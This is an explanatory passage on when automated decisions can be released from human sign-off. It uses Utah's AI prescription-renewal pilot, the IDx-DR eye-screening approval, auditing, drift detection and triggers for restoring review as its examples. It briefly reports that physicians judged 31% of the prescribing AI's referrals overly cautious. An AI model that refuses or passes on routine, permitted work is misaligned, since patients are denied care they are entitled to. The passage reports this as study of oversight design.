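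The age of the oldest case gives the earliest warning that a queue is growing. With four reviewers and 60 cases arriving an hour, the wait grows by 15 minutes every hour, so a manager could see the problem on the first morning. A count of lapsed cases would stay at zero for ten hours, because the first cases to miss the two-hour window arrive after eight hours. Neither measure would have revealed the problem at Cigna, where doctors could clear a batch in seconds, but the time they spent on each case did.

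## How a decision can be released from sign-off and when to take it back

A lender that sees these signs of overload can hire more officers, slow the system down, or stop requiring an officer's approval for some loans. It can choose the last option without a general view about people and machines, by setting conditions in advance, checking that they are met, and requiring approval again if one fails.

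### Six conditions for release

The lender would first measure the system's errors on its own applicants, because a vendor's test data may include few people like them. It would also need to be able to see and undo the errors the system makes after release. A bad approval shows up as missed payments, but a wrongly refused applicant usually goes away, so refusals don't meet this condition unless the lender reopens some of them.

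Capping the size of each loan and the number of unreviewed loans per day limits the damage from unforeseen errors. If the system can make at most 200 unreviewed loans a day of up to $8,000 each, a fault can put at most $1.6 million a day at risk. The lender should also decide who pays when the system is wrong, give applicants a way to have a person reconsider a decision, and write down the conditions under which officers must approve loans again.

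The four positions would respond differently:

| Condition | Approval first | Veto or override | No sign-off | No reliance on individual reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured performance on the people served | Accept, but as only part of the case | Accept | Accept as the main test | Accept, with public scrutiny before adoption |
| Visible and reversible errors | Accept | Accept | Accept visibility, reject reversibility as a fixed rule | Accept |
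| Limit on harm per case and in total | Accept | Accept | Accept if it prevents more than it costs | Accept |
| Named party who is liable | Accept, but want a person to answer too | Accept | Accept | Accept, unless it is the reviewer |
| Route of appeal | Accept, but too late for serious decisions | Accept | Reject if human appeals make results worse | Accept as an extra |
| Trigger that restores approval | Accept | Accept | Reject if reviewers would do worse than the faulty system | Reject, and suspend the system instead |

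Some supporters of hard gates would reject the whole list of conditions when the decision is, for example, to refuse a patient surgery, because they think the patient is owed a human decision however well the software performs. Supporters of autonomy reasonably object to requiring reversibility, since nobody can undo a defibrillator's shock, yet few people want a doctor to have to approve it.

The disagreement about what should trigger a return to human sign-off is mostly practical. Suppose the error rate of a lender's model rises from 2% to 8%, and the lender brings back an officer who catches 40% of the errors but wrongly overturns 3% of the correct decisions. The error rate falls only to about 7.6%. Returning to the previous version of the model would reduce errors far more, if that version still works.

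### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah is testing a staged release of this kind. In January 2026, the state announced that the company Doctronic would use AI to renew prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes the programme as the first state-approved one in the country to let an AI system take part legally in such decisions.

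A 2024 law lets Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy temporarily waive particular state rules for a company, but not federal law. KUER's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law doesn't technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions either, but that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene.

A patient proves her identity, photographs the label on her pill bottle, and answers the system's questions about her condition, side effects, allergies and other drugs. The system also checks a prescription network for anything more recent. It can then renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or pass the case to a physician, but it can't start a new drug or change a dose. It can renew about 190 drugs, including antidepressants, asthma inhalers and blood thinners, but no controlled substances.

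Doctronic and the state signed their contract in October 2025. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases, which move from a hard gate to monitoring:

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy | Hard gate |
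| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards | Soft gate, override afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5% to 10% of renewals each month | Monitoring |

In phase two, a patient may already have taken the drug when a physician finds a mistake. The physician can still stop the rest of a 90-day supply, so a review the next day protects the patient much better than one a month later. The contract doesn't set a deadline for the review.

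The state has since made phase one harder to leave. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group, and still needs the office's approval to do so. Under the original rule, 250 patients spread over 190 drugs would have left many drugs with one case or none. The state also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms.

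### The medical board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state on 20 April to suspend the pilot immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They complained that they had heard of the agreement only once the system was live. They also argued that a refill gives a physician the chance to adjust the dose, look for side effects and new drug interactions, and check that the treatment still works. Without that review, they wrote, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

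The next day, the state refused to suspend the pilot. Its reply, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), said that physicians were still reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the normal standard of care. The state added that it could change or cancel the pilot if Doctronic didn't meet safety benchmarks, and it invited the board to examine the results. The board is only advisory, so it couldn't impose a suspension.

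This was a reasonable answer to a request to stop phase one, but not to the board's objection to the later phases, because the state was relying on a review that phase two postpones and phase three mostly removes. The American College of Physicians urged the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals without clear, independently validated evidence that they are safe. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group that also wants the pilot suspended, doubts the protection in phase one too, because physicians under pressure to approve quickly may supervise in name only.

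The office and the board have since formed a joint working group. The pilot was still in phase one after seven months, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The pilot's first term was due to end in October 2026, and it will continue only if the office extends it.

### The first results

In May, the state published a data sheet on the pilot's first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. Physicians considered 31% of those referrals overly cautious. The office wrote that overcaution was welcome in a new system and that it wasn't rushing to reduce it.

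Some reports give the share of recommended renewals that physicians agreed with as 91% and others as 97%, and both figures come from this data sheet. The first physician to review a case agreed 91% of the time. In the other 9%, he wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second physician then reviewed the case. At least one of the two accepted the renewal in 97% of cases.

The agreement rate is 91%. A second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the rate but not lower it. If second physicians had also reviewed the accepted renewals, they might have questioned some of those.

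At these rates, the system recommended 720 renewals for every 1,000 requests. The first physician questioned about 65 of them, and neither physician accepted about 22. Under phase two rules, all 720 would have gone straight to the pharmacy. The system also did not recommend renewing about 87 requests that physicians thought it could have renewed.

Some disagreement is normal. *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides that the State of Utah prepared for the board, reports that physicians agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other. But this doesn't show that the system's decisions were accurate, because the physicians worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal from the information that its system had gathered. If the system didn't ask about a supplement that interferes with a blood thinner, the physician might not know the patient was taking it.

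The state has begun to deal with both weaknesses. It has started an independent evaluation, and in May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) whether the pilot should require access to the patient's existing health record. The slides list better record requirements among the improvements.

The passing score also matters. Doctronic's contract names the measures, such as agreement with physicians, but sets no minimum. The state was stricter with Legion Health, which renews psychiatric prescriptions. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Legion needs more than 98% agreement on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. Companies whose AI diagnoses and treats simple conditions, such as mild acne, need at least 95%. Doctronic would fail both tests at 91% but pass the 95% one at 97%, so a company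 shouldn't be able to choose afterwards which figure to use.

### How much a clean record proves

About three months into the pilot, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the disagreements between its system and its physicians as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. Testers who tried to misuse the system found weaknesses.

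A clean record can rule out frequent errors but not rare ones, as the 3/n limit showed for drug doses. That limit is the error rate p at which n independent cases would all be free of serious errors only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

| Cases without a serious error | 95% upper limit on the error rate | Serious errors in the next 1,000 cases, at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 12 |
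| 1,250 | 0.24% | 2.4 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or one in 10,000 | 0.1 |

Even if phase one produced no serious errors, there could still be 12 among the next 1,000 patients. This is a good reason to limit phase two to 1,000 patients and have a physician read every case. The original plan then moves to sampling after 1,250 cases, which is enough to rule out an error rate of one in 400 renewals but far too few to rule out one in 10,000.

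The rule also assumes that reviewers recognise every serious error. If they catch only a share c of them, the limit becomes:

p ≈ 3 / (n × c)

If reviewers catch 40% of errors, the upper limit on the error rate is 3% after 250 cases in which they find none, and showing that errors occur less than once in 10,000 cases would take 75,000 such cases. A single error also raises the number of cases needed. With one serious error in n cases, the upper limit is about 4.7/n, so Doctronic would need nearly 2,000 cases to reach the limit it would reach after 1,250 with no errors.

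Whether 0.24% is good enough depends on what the system replaces. If physicians make a serious error in one renewal out of 500, then 1,500 clean cases would be good evidence that the system is no worse. A supporter of autonomy would accept that evidence, but a supporter of hard gates might still ask for 30,000 cases when a wrong renewal could kill someone. The published results don't include the physicians' error rate, so they can't show that the system meets even the easier standard.

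Chance can also affect whether a system meets a pass mark based on agreement. To score above 98% on 250 requests, Legion can have at most four disagreements. A system with a long-run agreement rate of 97% would pass about one time in eight, and one with a rate of 99% would fail about one time in nine.

These figures apply only to the version of the system that physicians tested. One of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals after seeing which refusals were overly cautious. That may well help patients, but the looser version will approve cases that the earlier one passed to a physician, and the earlier version's clean record is least informative about those cases.

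### The eye test that needs no doctor

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina and eventually cause blindness, so people with diabetes need regular eye checks, but many miss them. In April 2018, the FDA cleared IDx-DR, the first system it had allowed to give a screening result without a clinician also interpreting the images. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph both eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in 12 months.

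Michael Abràmoff, the eye specialist who founded the company, and his colleagues published the trial behind this decision in 2018. They recruited 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites and could fully analyse 819. Staff with no experience of eye photography took the pictures after four hours of training. Professional photographers also took more detailed images, which an independent reading centre graded without seeing the software's answers. The researchers fixed the software version and the pass marks before the trial began.

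The system found 87.2% of the people with more than mild disease (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others (its specificity). The pass marks were 85% and 82.5%. Sensitivity passed narrowly, and its 95% confidence interval, 81.8% to 91.2%, extended below the pass mark.

This is a better test than the one in Utah, because the people who determined the right answers had better images and didn't depend on the software for their information. The system still missed 25 of the 198 people with more than mild disease. A regulator that demanded fewer than one miss in 10,000 tests would have rejected it, and many of those patients would probably have had no test at all.

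Missed cases are also more serious than false alarms. Suppose 1,000 people take the test and 100 have the disease. The system refers 87 of those 100, along with about 84 healthy people. It clears the other 13 with the disease and about 816 healthy people. A specialist examines everyone referred, so a false alarm is corrected after an extra appointment. Nobody examines the 13 missed cases, so those people depend on coming back for the next test. That is usually soon enough because the disease tends to progress slowly.

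The company accepts liability for the system's diagnostic performance and carries malpractice insurance. This puts the cost of an error on the party best able to prevent it, since the company chose the software's cut-offs and a family doctor can't check a retinal diagnosis.

Liability is less clear in Utah, where a licensed physician's name is on every prescription renewal, even after that physician has stopped reviewing cases individually. The contract shields the physician from some state disciplinary action, but patients can still sue. Doctronic's terms of service at first disclaimed liability, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The state now bars companies from broadly disclaiming liability and requires them to carry insurance. Michelle Mello, a Stanford law professor quoted in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting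 with a new role for AI*, says the courts haven't worked out who is liable, mostly because nobody has yet asked them to decide.

Later studies of AI eye screening are encouraging on access but mixed on accuracy. In 2024, Risa Wolf and colleagues published a randomised trial of 164 young people with diabetes. Everyone offered the AI test at their clinic completed an eye exam within six months, compared with 22% of those referred to a specialist in the usual way. But when Aaron Lee and colleagues tested seven AI screening systems on images from nearly 24,000 American veterans in 2021, sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86%. They didn't name the systems, so the study isn't evidence against IDx-DR in particular, but the range shows why a hospital should test a system on its own patients before letting it work alone.

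### Auditing cases that nobody reviewed

Once decisions no longer need sign-off, the easiest safeguard is to have someone read a random sample of them. The sample has to be random because complaints and appeals reveal only the errors that people notice. Someone other than the vendor should draw the sample.

Utah's phase three sets the audit sample as a percentage, which can mislead because the chance of including an error depends on how many cases are read. Suppose the system handles 2,000 renewals a month and 1% of them are wrong. A 5% audit covers 100 cases and has a 63% chance of including at least one error, while a 10% audit has an 87% chance. If the system handles only 100 renewals a month, a 5% audit covers five cases and has about a 5% chance. A minimum number of cases would therefore be safer than a percentage alone, especially for small groups of patients. Auditors also miss errors,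 so the share they catch needs testing.

An audit shows whether a reviewer would have decided differently. To learn whether releasing the decision affects patients, the state could send a random tenth of cases through the old approval step and compare outcomes between the two groups. If physicians' approval makes no difference to hospital visits or drug reactions, that is much stronger evidence for release than a high agreement rate. This comparison works only for fairly common outcomes. To detect a rise in drug reactions from 1% to 2%, the state would need about 2,300 patients in each group.

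Drift is a gradual change in the cases, or in how well the system handles them. The lender could look for it by tracking the approval rate for each type of applicant. The weekly-paid applicants whose income the model misread make up 30 of its 3,000 daily cases. If the fault cuts their approval rate from 60% to 40%, the overall rate falls by only 0.2 percentage points, too little to distinguish from ordinary daily variation. Within the group, the lender would see about 36 approvals in three days instead of 54, a gap that chance would rarely produce.

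Watching many groups also produces false alarms. If each group's alarm goes off by chance about once in 370 days, a lender watching 50 groups will get a false alarm about once a week. The lender still needs the audit, because the approval rate won't change if the fault wrongly approves as many people as it wrongly refuses.

### Rules for restoring approval

Some events should restore the gate at once. In Utah's pilots of AI diagnosis and treatment, a company must report a severe adverse event, a critical system failure or a data breach within 24 hours. The report pauses the autonomous part of the service and returns every case to physician review. Doctronic's original contract has no automatic pause. The office can demand a plan to fix a problem or cancel the agreement, but it has to decide to do so while patients are still using the service.

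For ordinary errors, the organisation needs a number. Suppose it audits 200 cases a month and considers an error rate of 1% acceptable, so it expects about two errors in the sample. The table shows the chance that each trigger restores approval in a given month:

| True error rate | Trigger at four errors | Trigger at six errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (acceptable) | 14% | 2% |
| 2% | 57% | 21% |
| 4% | 96% | 81% |

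With a trigger at four errors, the organisation would bring reviewers back needlessly about once every seven months. A trigger at six would reduce that to about once every five years, but the organisation would then take nearly five months on average to notice that the error rate had doubled. The lower trigger is better for blood thinners and the higher one for allergy tablets. A larger sample would allow both fewer needless recalls of reviewers and faster detection.

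A change to the system should also be a trigger, even if nothing has gone wrong. Mello warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor makes significant changes to an accepted system without the scrutiny the system first received. If there is a new model, new drugs or a new kind of patient, the affected cases could return to phase one while the rest continue as before.

All of these rules depend on having enough people to review cases. The lender that lets 2,700 decisions a day through without review would need 90 more officers to review them all at fifteen minutes each. It won't have them when the alarm goes off, and the ten officers it does have may be out of practice. So the rule has to specify what happens to cases the officers can't get to. The lender might restore approval only for the affected group, go back to an earlier version of the model, or stop taking applications until the queue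 is manageable. After fixing the fault, the lender restarts its count of clean cases from zero.
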